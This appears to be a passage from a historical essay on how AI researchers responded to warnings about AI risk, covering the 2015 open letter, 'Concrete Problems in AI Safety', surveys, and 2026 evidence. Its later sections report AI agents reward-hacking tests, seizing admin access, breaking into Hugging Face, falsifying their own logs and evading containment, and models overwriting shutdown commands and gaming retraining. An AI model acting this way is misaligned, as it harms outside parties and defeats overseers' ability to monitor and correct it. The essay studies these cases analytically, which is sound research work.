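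Bart Selman, the AAAI panel's other chair, spoke on Sunday 4 January in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?". Bostrom, Tallinn and Musk also spoke, and Yudkowsky and Shane Legg sat on the discussion panel. In *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled a general feeling in 2009 that developments in AI needed careful study but no urgent action. His slides describe the warnings, which had come from outside AI, as "felt to be too alarmist and perhaps 'over-hyped.'"

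Five years later, Selman saw a change of sentiment among "a good fraction" of AI researchers. He referred to a series of events but singled out progress in machine perception, which was starting to work after more than fifty years. Researchers had long had methods for reasoning, searching and planning, but those methods needed somebody to supply a description of the scene. A robot might be able to plan an excellent route around a person without being able to detect that the person was there. Selman's example was Stanley, Stanford's 2005 car, which he described as driving around "blind". Once a program could turn camera images into a list of objects, researchers could apply decades of older work to that list.

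Selman conceded that his colleagues had not predicted this, and that many of them had moved on from neural networks before there was enough computing power and data to make them work. He also did not think the remaining problems were small. As an example, he borrowed a sentence from Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, about a large ball that crashed through a table because it was made of Styrofoam. Readers understand that "it" means the table, but Selman did not know whether machines could acquire the common sense to work that out.

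As a chair of the panel, Selman was well placed to know what its members had felt, and his audience, which included Bostrom and Yudkowsky, may not have welcomed his account. His "good fraction" is much less reliable, because he gave no count and the people who had flown to Puerto Rico to discuss AI safety were not a fair sample of the field.

Selman also reported that researchers had no consensus about what to do. In 1975, molecular biologists could physically contain their experiments and ban some of them. AI researchers could perhaps agree to ban lethal autonomous drones, but not the face recognition inside them, which already existed. He preferred to add safeguards, such as provable limits on a system's behaviour or a separate program to monitor it. His slide calls this "Friendly AI by design" and credits Russell, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was on the panel that evening, had coined the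 term "Friendly AI".

### The open letter and the money

The institute circulated an open letter at the meeting and made it public on 12 January, with more than 150 original signatories. It is only four paragraphs long and does not mention extinction. It asks for research on how to gain the benefits of AI while avoiding the pitfalls, and adds that AI systems must do what people want them to do. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wrote an accompanying document that divides the technical work into four parts, and the factory controller can illustrate each of them:

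- Verification asks whether the builders built the system right. A controller that misreads its own water gauge because of a programming error fails here.
- Validity asks whether they built the right system. A controller that takes all 100 units of water exactly as its score requires, and leaves the town dry, passes verification and fails here.
- Security asks whether an intruder could take the controller over.
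- Control asks whether people can still fix the system if they got it wrong.

Most engineers would have found the first three familiar. The outsiders' worries about shutdown belong in the control category, where the document quotes Horvitz's questions about superintelligences that do not act in accordance with human wishes.

The letter is so mild that a signature on it reveals little about the signer's fears. Tegmark was looking for common ground, and he found enough to get the signature of Etzioni, who thought one-sided press coverage of the risks was giving the field a bad name. The letter did establish that a prominent researcher could endorse work on AI safety without embarrassment.

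Musk then gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research grants, and in July 2015 it announced awards to 37 projects. In 2012 Muehlhauser could not afford a proper research team. Computer scientists could now apply for grants while staying at their own universities, without having to join MIRI or agree with Yudkowsky.

### Objections from the field's leaders

Andrew Ng, a member of the AAAI panel who had become chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, was not persuaded. In March 2015 he said that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Nobody has landed on Mars yet, and it would take generations of visible settlement to fill the planet, so there is no need to worry about crowding now. The comparison depends on Ng's assumption that the dangers of AI would also become visible long before they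 were serious. The outsiders argued for starting early largely because that might not happen.

Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, argued in interviews that people want to survive and dominate because evolution gave them those drives, and that engineers have no reason to build the same drives into machines. He was right about evolution, and his argument rebuts the premise of most films about robots. But it does not address Omohundro's chess robot, which would avoid being switched off even without an inborn urge to survive. LeCun also stressed how little machines could do, saying as late as 2017 that their general intelligence was not even close to a rat's.

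Etzioni complained, in a passage quoted by Marginal Revolution, that the dystopian vision "equates intelligence with autonomy". A program can be superb at chess and never start a game unless somebody asks it to. This argument is close to Karnofsky's case for tool AI and is open to the same reply, that builders may add autonomy if they find it useful.

Etzioni had signed the letter, however, and the two sides disagreed less about what to do than their language suggested. *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (Krakovna, 2015) summarises a review by Scott Alexander of the blog Slate Star Codex. He found that sceptics and believers both wanted a few bright people to start on the problem, without panic or bans, and differed only in emphasis. That description fits several of the researchers who had answered Kruel, but not Ng's remark, which gives no reason to start work on the problem.

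### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

In June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave researchers who build learning systems specific problems to work on. Three of its six authors worked at Google Brain and one at OpenAI, which Musk had helped to found a few months earlier. The other two, Paul Christiano of Berkeley and Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, had attended the 2015 conference in Puerto Rico. Dario Amodei had commented on a draft of Karnofsky's criticisms in 2012.

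"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is about accidents, which it defines as unintended harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. It sorts accidents by where the design went wrong. A designer may choose a bad objective, choose a good one that is impractical to check often, or choose a good one but build a system that learns badly. The paper describes five problems across these categories and illustrates them with a robot that cleans offices.

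| Problem | How the robot goes wrong | Nearest earlier worry |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because that is quicker | Objectives that leave out things people value |
| Reward hacking | It closes its eyes so that it sees no mess | Wireheading and the delusion box |
| Scalable oversight | It throws out somebody's phone because people cannot check every item | Machines that must learn what people want |
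| Safe exploration | It tries putting a wet mop in an electrical socket | Little in the outsiders' work, but an established topic in machine learning |
| Distributional shift | It uses harsh factory cleaning methods in an office | The network that learned to recognise the weather |

The vase example illustrates the same problem as the flower bed, and Amodei and colleagues explain it much as Russell had. Their contribution was to suggest experiments. A researcher could put a simulated robot in a room full of vases, reward it only for moving a block, change the room every time, and see whether the robot learned from some general rule to leave the vases alone.

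One rule they proposed limits how much the machine may change its environment. Without the factory, all 100 units of water would flow on to the town and the fishery. If the controller may alter that flow by at most 40 units, it uses 40 and leaves 60, which covers the town's 40 and the fishery's 10. The managers don't have to tell it that the town or the fishery exists, whereas under the repaired score they had to think of each one in turn. They still have to choose the limit of 40 and define what counts as a change. If the rule penalises any difference from the starting state, the machine will resist changes it did not cause, including those other people make. Amodei and colleagues suggested comparing the result with what would have happened if the machine had done nothing, but added that stopping can itself do damage, for instance when a robot is carrying a heavy box.

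Amodei and colleagues described reward hacking as a generalisation of wireheading and gave a real example. Researchers had used a genetic algorithm, which tries random variations and keeps the best, to design a circuit that would keep time. The algorithm instead produced a radio that picked up the regular signals of a nearby computer. Amodei and colleagues also proposed building more realistic versions of Ring and Orseau's delusion box, so that people could test ordinary learning systems in them.

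"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" deliberately omits much of the outsiders' case. Amodei and colleagues thought that talk of superintelligent agents with bad objectives was unnecessary for discussing accidents and could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They left out the intelligence explosion and the question of whether intelligence corrects a bad objective, and mentioned resistance to shutdown only in a parenthesis. Omohundro's argument about resources appears only as a suggestion that designers might penalise a robot for getting into a position of influence, such as carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. Deception, the subject of Bostrom's treacherous turn, gets one sentence, as a caveat about one of ten proposed remedies. Designers could plant a tempting flaw as a "trip wire" and stop any system that exploited it, but a sufficiently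 capable system might see through the trick and do less obvious harm elsewhere.

The omissions made the paper easy to accept. A reader who thought superintelligence was centuries away could still want a robot that doesn't knock over vases. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged the work of FHI and MIRI, which they called more philosophical than their own, and they expected practical research to help with long-term risks too. That may well be true of side effects, since a good general rule might carry over to stronger systems. It is less obvious for concealment, because good behaviour in tests gives little assurance about a system that can recognise when it is being tested.

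*Concrete Problems* also drew criticism for being too far from ordinary practice, though it presents itself as the practical alternative to talk of superintelligence. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the earlier paper's categories with a real case each and looks for difficulties that such frameworks do not adequately address.

### Etzioni's survey and the reply

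Etzioni still thought that the press had the experts' opinion wrong, and in March 2016 he tried to measure it. He wrote to 193 fellows of the AAAI, a title that the society gives to distinguished researchers, and asked when they thought people would achieve superintelligence as Bostrom defines it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 of them (41%) answered:

| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
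|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

He published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September, under a headline stating that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He counted anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, so he added the 54 respondents who gave that answer to the 20 who answered "never".

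*Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, by Russell and the Yale political scientist Allan Dafoe, replied that Etzioni had not asked anybody about a threat. Russell had taken part in the survey and answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had in effect counted him among the unworried. Dafoe and Russell also observed that nobody dismisses climate change because its worst effects are decades off, and that *Superintelligence* expressly does not claim that a breakthrough is near. Unlike Etzioni, Müller and Bostrom had asked about outcomes, and more than half of the most-cited authors who responded gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity.

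Dafoe and Russell were right about the question. The answer choices in Etzioni's survey were also too coarse to show how sure anyone was. A fellow who saw a 20% chance of superintelligence within 25 years would have ticked the same box as one who saw a 1% chance. But Dafoe and Russell's own figure comes from only 29 people, and it includes outcomes that are merely bad on balance. Etzioni's survey did establish, more narrowly, that very few of the field's senior figures expected superintelligence soon, and that a quarter of those who answered did not expect it at all.

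In a response dated 2 November, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He stood by the survey, calling it unique data, and said time would tell on the details of the arguments.

### What machine-learning researchers thought of Russell's argument

Better data already existed, and Dafoe had helped to collect it. In May and June 2016, some months before the exchange with Etzioni, he and four others surveyed everyone who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), released the following May, reports responses from 352 of 1,634 researchers, or 21%. Nonrespondents had about two-thirds more citations on average than respondents, though citations did not predict when a respondent expected human-level AI. The invitation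 did not mention the topic, so nobody could decline because of it, as Hubert Dreyfus had declined Müller and Bostrom's survey. FHI, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy helped fund the work, and three of the five people who ran the survey belonged to FHI.

The survey gave respondents an excerpt from Russell's argument and asked whether it pointed at an important problem.

| Is it an important problem? | Share |
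|---|---|
| Not a real problem | 11% |
| Not an important problem | 19% |
| Moderately important | 31% |
| Important | 34% |
| Among the most important in the field | 5% |

So 70% of the machine-learning researchers who answered thought the problem was at least moderately important. The AAAI panel had not mentioned Omohundro's paper seven years earlier, but now most of these researchers accepted that an argument of this general kind was about a real problem.

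Respondents next rated how valuable it was to work on the problem now, compared with other problems in the field. 63% answered less valuable or much less valuable, 28% about as valuable, and only about 8% more valuable. If the same people answered both questions, at least a third of them thought that the problem mattered but that other work was more valuable at the time. David Plaisted had taken much the same position when he told Kruel that he was not worried "right now". Alon Halevy had been calm because he thought the problem was easy, but only 26% of respondents rated it easier than other problems, and 33% rated it harder.

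They were more doubtful about the argument for an intelligence explosion. Half thought it unlikely or quite unlikely to be broadly correct, and 29% thought it likely or quite likely. They gave a median chance of 10% that machines would become vastly better than people at everything within two years of matching them, compared with the 5% given by the most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey. Their median chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%. Even so, 48% wanted society to give more priority to research on minimising the risks of AI, and only 12% wanted less. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 63%, because the question covered AI risks in general. A researcher who saw little point in studying Russell's problem might still have wanted more work on, say, the reliability of driverless cars.

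Grace (2017) reported separately on a question about whether people's concerns rested on misunderstandings of AI research. Most of the 118 respondents thought they largely did. Grace grouped the explanations that 74 of them wrote, and the most common themes seemed to her to be versions of one view at different levels of generality. On this view, current systems succeed at narrow, carefully specified tasks, often fail at slight variations, and are nowhere near an AI that could live successfully as a rat. She deferred to the respondents on the state of the art, but suspected that some had misread the disagreement because they assumed nobody worries about a danger decades away, and so concluded that anyone who is worried must expect it soon.

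### The same survey eight years on

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a second conference, this time at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met in 2009, and its participants drew up a set of principles for AI. Meetings like this reached the people who chose to attend, so the survey series, which its organisers repeated in 2022, 2023 and 2024, is a better guide to everyone else's views. The organisers ran the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The figures below for that round come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), published by the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

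| | First round | Latest round |
|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | May–June 2016 | December 2024 |
| Publication | May 2017 | September 2026 |
| Researchers invited | Authors at two conferences | Authors at six conferences and journals |
| Response rate | 21% | 10% |
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | 2042 |
| Median chance of the worst outcomes | 5% | 10% |
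| Share wanting more priority for safety research | 48% | 72% |

The comparison is rough. The later sample is broader, and its organisers think it has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at such venues. The figures for the worst outcomes also come from different questions, and the later question covers permanent and severe human disempowerment as well as extinction. The median answer to that question was 5% in 2023, so at least some of the rise is recent.

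Opinion on Russell's problem seems to have moved less. The LessWrong post *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* reports that 41% of respondents in the 2023 round called it "very important", the second-highest answer. In 2016, 34% chose the second-highest answer. In the 2023 round, 46% also said that a powerful AI with badly set goals deserves substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, while 83% said the same of AI that makes it easier to spread false information.

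## What later AI systems showed about the warnings

In 2016, machine-learning researchers could say whether they found Russell's argument convincing, but had few capable systems to check it against. By 2026 they had large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers train these models further with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and completed tasks. Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. With access to a command line or a web browser, such a model can work for hours or days without a person approving each step.

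The outsiders had reasoned about machines that had a utility function, but developers don't write one into a language model. They reward some behaviour and discourage other behaviour during training, and the resulting tendencies are stored in billions of numbers that nobody can read directly. If such a system has an objective, it comes from that training and from the instructions it is given.

### Objectives and cheating

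The argument about objectives predicted that a capable system would score well by doing things its builders did not want. This happened in June 2026, when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks (METR, 2026). The test was meant to find the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. It counted a model as cheating if it exploited bugs in the test environment or used disallowed strategies instead of solving the problem. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

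The result depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The estimates differ so much because they depend on how cheating is counted. Suppose a model tries ten tasks that would each take a person a day. It solves three honestly, cheats on three and fails four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 43% if the tester excludes those three attempts. Only the 60% figure puts its time horizon above a day.

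METR did not consider any of its estimates robust. It also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so GPT-5.6 Sol might cheat more or less often under different conditions.

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes similar behaviour in training. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. Another had to publish a post that carried a particular time. The page it was using had no way to set the time, so the agent took administrator control of the machine to change it. The instruction did not tell the agent to leave the machine's security alone, much as the delivery robot's score did not account for flowers. OpenAI found that cheating increased over the training runs that contributed to one of its research models. Most of the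 cheating was looking up answers on public websites or in old versions of files, and OpenAI points out that developers sometimes want a model to find shortcuts.

These cases support the outsiders' claims that people leave things out of objectives and that capable systems exploit the omissions. But the mechanism differs from the one the outsiders described, in which an ideal agent has an internal objective and consults it before every action. OpenAI applied rewards during training, which reinforced whatever behavior had led to a high score. METR was testing GPT-5.6 Sol, not training it, so cheating earned the model no reward. It may have cheated because cheating had led to high scores during training.

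A habit of this kind should be easier to remove than a bad utility function, because developers can stop rewarding it. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, but that others can still get through as tasks become more complex. Its engineers face much the same problem as the factory managers who added the town to the score and then had to account for the fishery.

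### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. It switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proved it had got in. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents got into Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

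OpenAI let three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, examine the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, including chains of thought. In their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that most of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The trouble began with the 198 tasks, out of 898, that no model had ever solved. OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was nearly fifty times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

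Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any of their tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. According to OpenAI's report, however, the agents were looking for solutions.

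Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The main motive was information about the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for roughly 30%, but an AI system made these judgements and the investigators had no time to check them carefully. The agents had no need to attack anyone. OpenAI was not running the check they feared, so they could have submitted their flags and passed.

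Wijk and colleagues found that agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was outside their assignment, and found no case in which an agent concluded that it was an intended part. One agent wrote that its task was impossible and its peers were taking part in the attack, so "we should continue". Early press coverage was milder. A July article in Fortune (2026) said that the AI did not know it was hacking and "was just completing a task". Even that account is consistent with Omohundro's warning, because his chess robot would have broken into computers just to play chess.

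The attack also bears on Loosemore's claim that a system intelligent enough to be dangerous would understand what people meant and act accordingly. These agents understood well enough, but that stopped only a few of them. One declined to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another asked to email a researcher for access to some data, and a fellow agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, although they were using a computer the agents had already broken into. A machine with a single formula for its objective would have judged the email only by its effect on the score. These agents seem closer to Loosemore's design, in which many weak constraints compete. He had expected the constraints to make such a machine safe, but in this case most of them were outweighed.

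OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". This is correct if the goal was to measure hacking skill honestly, but if the goal was to pass the test, the agents pursued it very persistently. The outsiders had said a bad objective would cause harm in this way.

### Resources, sacrifice and shutdown

Omohundro and Bostrom predicted that agents with very different goals would all seek resources, and the agents in the July incident did. Of the 100 that joined at the busiest time, 66 showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. Many had no clear idea how access to Hugging Face would help them but hoped to find something useful. Some wrote that they wanted to increase the group's general capabilities.

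Omohundro had also doubted that barriers would hold a system with a reason to get past them. In early July, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the software store they were using as a message board. It replaced the store, blocked the weak points it knew of and restarted its tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way to leave messages in the new store.

Agents may seek resources for two different reasons. An agent may work out that more access would help it, as Omohundro supposed, or it may have learned in training that trying to get around restrictions tends to be rewarded. OpenAI found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. It also suspects that training in teamwork led agents to collaborate without being asked. When an agent attacks a company without a clear idea of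 what it will gain, that looks more like a learned habit. The two explanations can both be true, but the difference affects the remedy, because an agent that can work out the value of access for itself may keep seeking it after its developers have removed the habit.

Unlike the chess robot, many of the agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs but that the others could learn something from about the scorer. Some thought they had already spoiled their chances by seeing the flag too early. One with a very large remaining budget reasoned that its own utility might be close to zero anyway, and called the sacrifice rational.

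Suppose such an agent has a 2% chance of passing, and an experiment will certainly end its run. If it cares only about its own score, it should refuse, because the experiment lowers its expected score by 0.02 and brings no benefit it values. Now suppose it gives the success of each of 100 other agents a thousandth of the weight it gives its own. If the experiment raises each one's chance of passing by 30 percentage points, the benefit to the others is worth 100 × 0.001 × 0.3 = 0.03 to the agent. That exceeds the 0.02 loss, so even this very slight concern for the others is enough reason to volunteer. Bostrom's exception for software whose copies can carry on fits these agents better than Omohundro's rule does, though most of the copies had tasks of their own.

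The incident provides little evidence about shutdown. Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. When Hugging Face cut off access the next day, some of the remaining agents reported that their credentials had stopped working, and one decided to wait for the service to recover.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critical review by researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a more direct test. Models received a request to shut down while working through a series of maths problems. Some overwrote the shutdown command, in some cases after being explicitly told not to. Training that rewards finished work could produce this behaviour, but so could the reasoning Omohundro described, and the result alone is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

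### Concealment

In a treacherous turn, a system hides an unwanted goal from its overseers and waits until they can no longer stop it. The agents of July 2026 did part of this. At least 20% of those Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7% falsified some of it. The falsified entries the investigators found were all small tests. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw affected the records its graders and monitors use, but Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The two reports may describe different records.

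In every case of tampering the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer. The investigators found only rare and weak signs that agents tried to deceive people, such as innocuous labels on malicious files sent to Hugging Face. The agents discussed their cheating openly in their chains of thought and dodged security checks mostly when a check blocked their next step, whereas the system Bostrom described would have been much more patient. A search of all the transcripts found that between three and six agents considered reporting another agent to a person, but none did.

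METR's June post on GPT-5.6 Sol describes more worrying behaviour. OpenAI reported incidents to METR, including attempts by the model to have another copy of itself hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR also saw the model reason about the test environment. Recognising a test is one of the abilities a treacherous turn requires, and Summerfield and colleagues describe an earlier study in which models were good at telling test conversations from real ones.

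METR nevertheless found the misbehaviour reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed the model cheating this openly and would probably also notice something worse. It also said it might become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Danaher had criticised similar reasoning, in which good behaviour is not treated as evidence of safety. METR's version is easier to defend because METR identified evidence that could settle the matter. If detected cheating falls from 20 runs in 100 to 2, the model may have stopped cheating or the monitor may be missing nine cases out of ten. Investigators with access to the company's internal systems could try to find out which.

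Goertzel had predicted that systems without good values would blunder before they learned to deceive. The record from 2026 fits this well, and it also fits Bostrom's fear that people would respond badly to the blunders. OpenAI's agents were leaving one another notes in training by mid-May, and one of its teams noticed some of this later that month. On 27 June an alert led its staff to the improvised message board, and they advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity connected with the July attack until 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. It concedes that some of these early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

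### How much the experiments prove

Much of the other evidence for deceptive AI comes from experiments designed to look for it. Summerfield and colleagues compare this work with the attempts of the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded all the interactions between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been cueing him without realising it. Ape-language researchers had relied on striking anecdotes and had never clearly defined what would count as language.

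Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people do not want. They object to its anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theories and needlessly mentalistic language. In one well-known experiment, researchers gave a model a goal such as making public transport more efficient, and told it to achieve this at all costs because nothing else mattered. When the model then came across information that its developers wanted something different, it sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism to pursue the original goal. Because the researchers had supplied the conflicting goal, the experiment could test only what a model would do with it.

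Another experiment avoids part of this problem. Researchers told a model that if it refused harmful requests, its developers would retrain it to be more compliant, and they reported that it sometimes gave answers designed to influence that training. This resembles Omohundro's prediction that a system will protect its present goals, and nobody had told the model to do it. But the researchers had told it the consequences of refusing, and its developers had presumably wanted it to refuse harmful requests.

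Summerfield and colleagues published their review a year before the Hugging Face attack, and some of their criticisms do not apply to it. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to succeed at all costs. The agents' instructions limited them to one specified weakness, and OpenAI was testing their hacking skill, not looking for disloyalty. The attack also did not take place in a simulation.

Other criticisms still apply. Wijk and colleagues inferred motives largely from chains of thought, which may not show a model's real reasons for acting. In one study in the review, researchers gave models a hint about the right answer. The models often switched to that answer, but mentioned the hint in only 20–30% of cases. The agents' written interest in the scorer may therefore not fully explain why they attacked, though it is much harder to doubt that about 700 of them did so.

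OpenAI later ran something like the missing control condition. By its own figure, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public version of ChatGPT. This is strong evidence against the idea of a machine with one fixed objective, since new instructions should make little difference to such a machine. The reduction is less reassuring when there are many agents. If 5% of 20,000 agents would misbehave, a hundredfold reduction still leaves ten, and it took only one agent to start the main message board.

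OpenAI calls the July incident an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, very long runs and messages from other agents. That description is fair, but OpenAI also reports that in May, during ordinary training, agents had improvised a message board and used other people's credentials.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more broadly sceptical in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal without becoming anything like a separate species, and they consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent. They recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan stresses the large gap between a model and a useful product. The hundredfold reduction supports this emphasis because it came from changing what surrounded the model. But the gap did not protect Hugging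 Face. The research model behind most of the attack was never a product, and OpenAI did not intend to release it.

### Tools and agents

Karnofsky had hoped that people would build tools instead of agents. A language model is a tool if it suggests a command and a person decides whether to run it, but it forms an agent with software that runs the command automatically and returns the result to the model. Karnofsky was right that programmers could separate the calculation from the action, but many chose not to, as his critics had predicted. OpenAI, for example, describes models that can work persistently for long periods as crucial for complex problems, and trains its leading models to divide work among several agents.

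The most capable systems did become agents, but they differed somewhat from those in the warnings. The chess robot has one goal for as long as it exists, while OpenAI's agents received a task, worked on it for a few days at most and stopped.

The investigation illustrates Yudkowsky's doubts about tools. Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages. One of the analysing agents overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively, and when the investigators asked a fourth to review the case, it suggested that the third might have been too harsh. The investigators saw no evidence of deliberate lying, but they were not confident that they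 would have caught it. They were using the model to inform people, much as Karnofsky had proposed, but they often had to rely on its analysis without verifying it.

### Claims that remain untested

There is no evidence that any of these systems had a stable final goal that lasted beyond its assigned task. The closest case in July was the agent that started the main message board. As its budget ran down, it passed its notes to a new agent that had the same task and much more time. The goal continued after the first agent's part in the work ended, but OpenAI had given both agents that goal. Without longer-lasting goals of their own, systems have little reason to attempt the patient deception that Bostrom described, and nobody has observed a full treacherous turn.

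No one has observed an intelligence explosion. METR judged in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible. The claims about a superintelligence with no serious rivals are therefore still about a hypothetical system.

The outside investigation of the July attack also had a narrow remit. It did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future inquiries to examine both questions and accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

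The claim most relevant to a catastrophe is that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. One of the leading agents on the message board sent others into Hugging Face's systems to look for a connection to the machines running its test. They found none, and the leading agent then seemed to abandon the attack. Its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget.

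## Explanations for the slow response

In 2010 the outsiders could not point to any agents that cheated on tests or broke into companies. That alone may explain why most AI researchers paid them little attention. People who were there, and others who have studied the episode since, have offered at least seven other explanations, from the outsiders' poor writing to the researchers' careers. Several could be true at once. Each also implies something about who should have changed their minds, and when, so each can be checked against what happened.

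Few first-hand accounts exist. The two fullest come from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and David Krueger, who joined Bengio's group at the University of Montreal as a master's student in 2013. Both recollections date from after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, by which time Bengio had become worried too. Researchers who never became worried had no reason to write about why they had been slow. Krueger has also told his story to a magazine and a parliamentary committee and co-written a report that lists possible reasons, so the accounts agree largely because most of them come from him.

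### No system to point to

If researchers were calm because no machine showed the problem, better machines should have worried them even without a better argument. Bengio's account closely fits this explanation. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), he recalls that human-level AI seemed "decades to centuries away" and that the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel like a threat. He read a preprint of Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* and understood its argument about AI that does not do what people intend, but still believed that AI research was on a good course. When ChatGPT came out, he looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was impressed, and GPT-4 impressed him further. He came to expect human-level AI within 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

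Russell's argument had not changed between 2019 and 2023, but the machines had, so Bengio's recollection suggests that they changed his view. ChatGPT had demonstrated ability, but it had not resisted shutdown or hidden a goal, so it mainly changed his estimate of when the danger might arrive. In a set of questions and answers from 2023, Bengio considers an objection much like Wang's about the Wright brothers and replies that he "used to think exactly like this", when he believed superhuman AI was 20 to 100 years away.

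The lack of capable systems explains the field's calm before 2012 better than its calm afterwards. In his memoir, *Diary of a Doomer*, Krueger recalls a professor who introduced deep learning in a five-minute lecture in 2009 and ended with the conventional wisdom that it didn't work. In late 2012 Krueger watched Geoffrey Hinton's online course, which included a network that wrote rambling text one character at a time and made up plausible new words. He had thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, but now it seemed more like a couple of decades, and he was alarmed. Bengio's group knew these results at least as well as he did but was not alarmed.

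Prospect's *Artificial intelligence* (2016), an essay written by an AI professor six years before ChatGPT, helps explain the field's later calm. According to the essay, many researchers believed that essential components of general intelligence were still missing. They had once treated beating human champions at chess as a benchmark, but the programs that did so used specialized techniques that did not carry over to other problems. Researchers who had seen this happen several times had some reason to expect that the next success would not carry over either.

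The essay concedes that deep learning was different, because shared techniques drove progress in Atari games, speech, images and Go. It also says that most AI and machine-learning researchers had largely dismissed deep learning until the few who persisted with it produced impressive results. Researchers who had misjudged their own field over a few years had little basis for confidence about the next fifty years.

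### No experiment to run

One possible explanation is that the outsiders argued from decision theory, while AI researchers were used to running programs. If so, interest should have risen once somebody turned the arguments into experiments, and it did rise after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared in 2016. But the program AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best Go players three months earlier, and that may also have raised interest.

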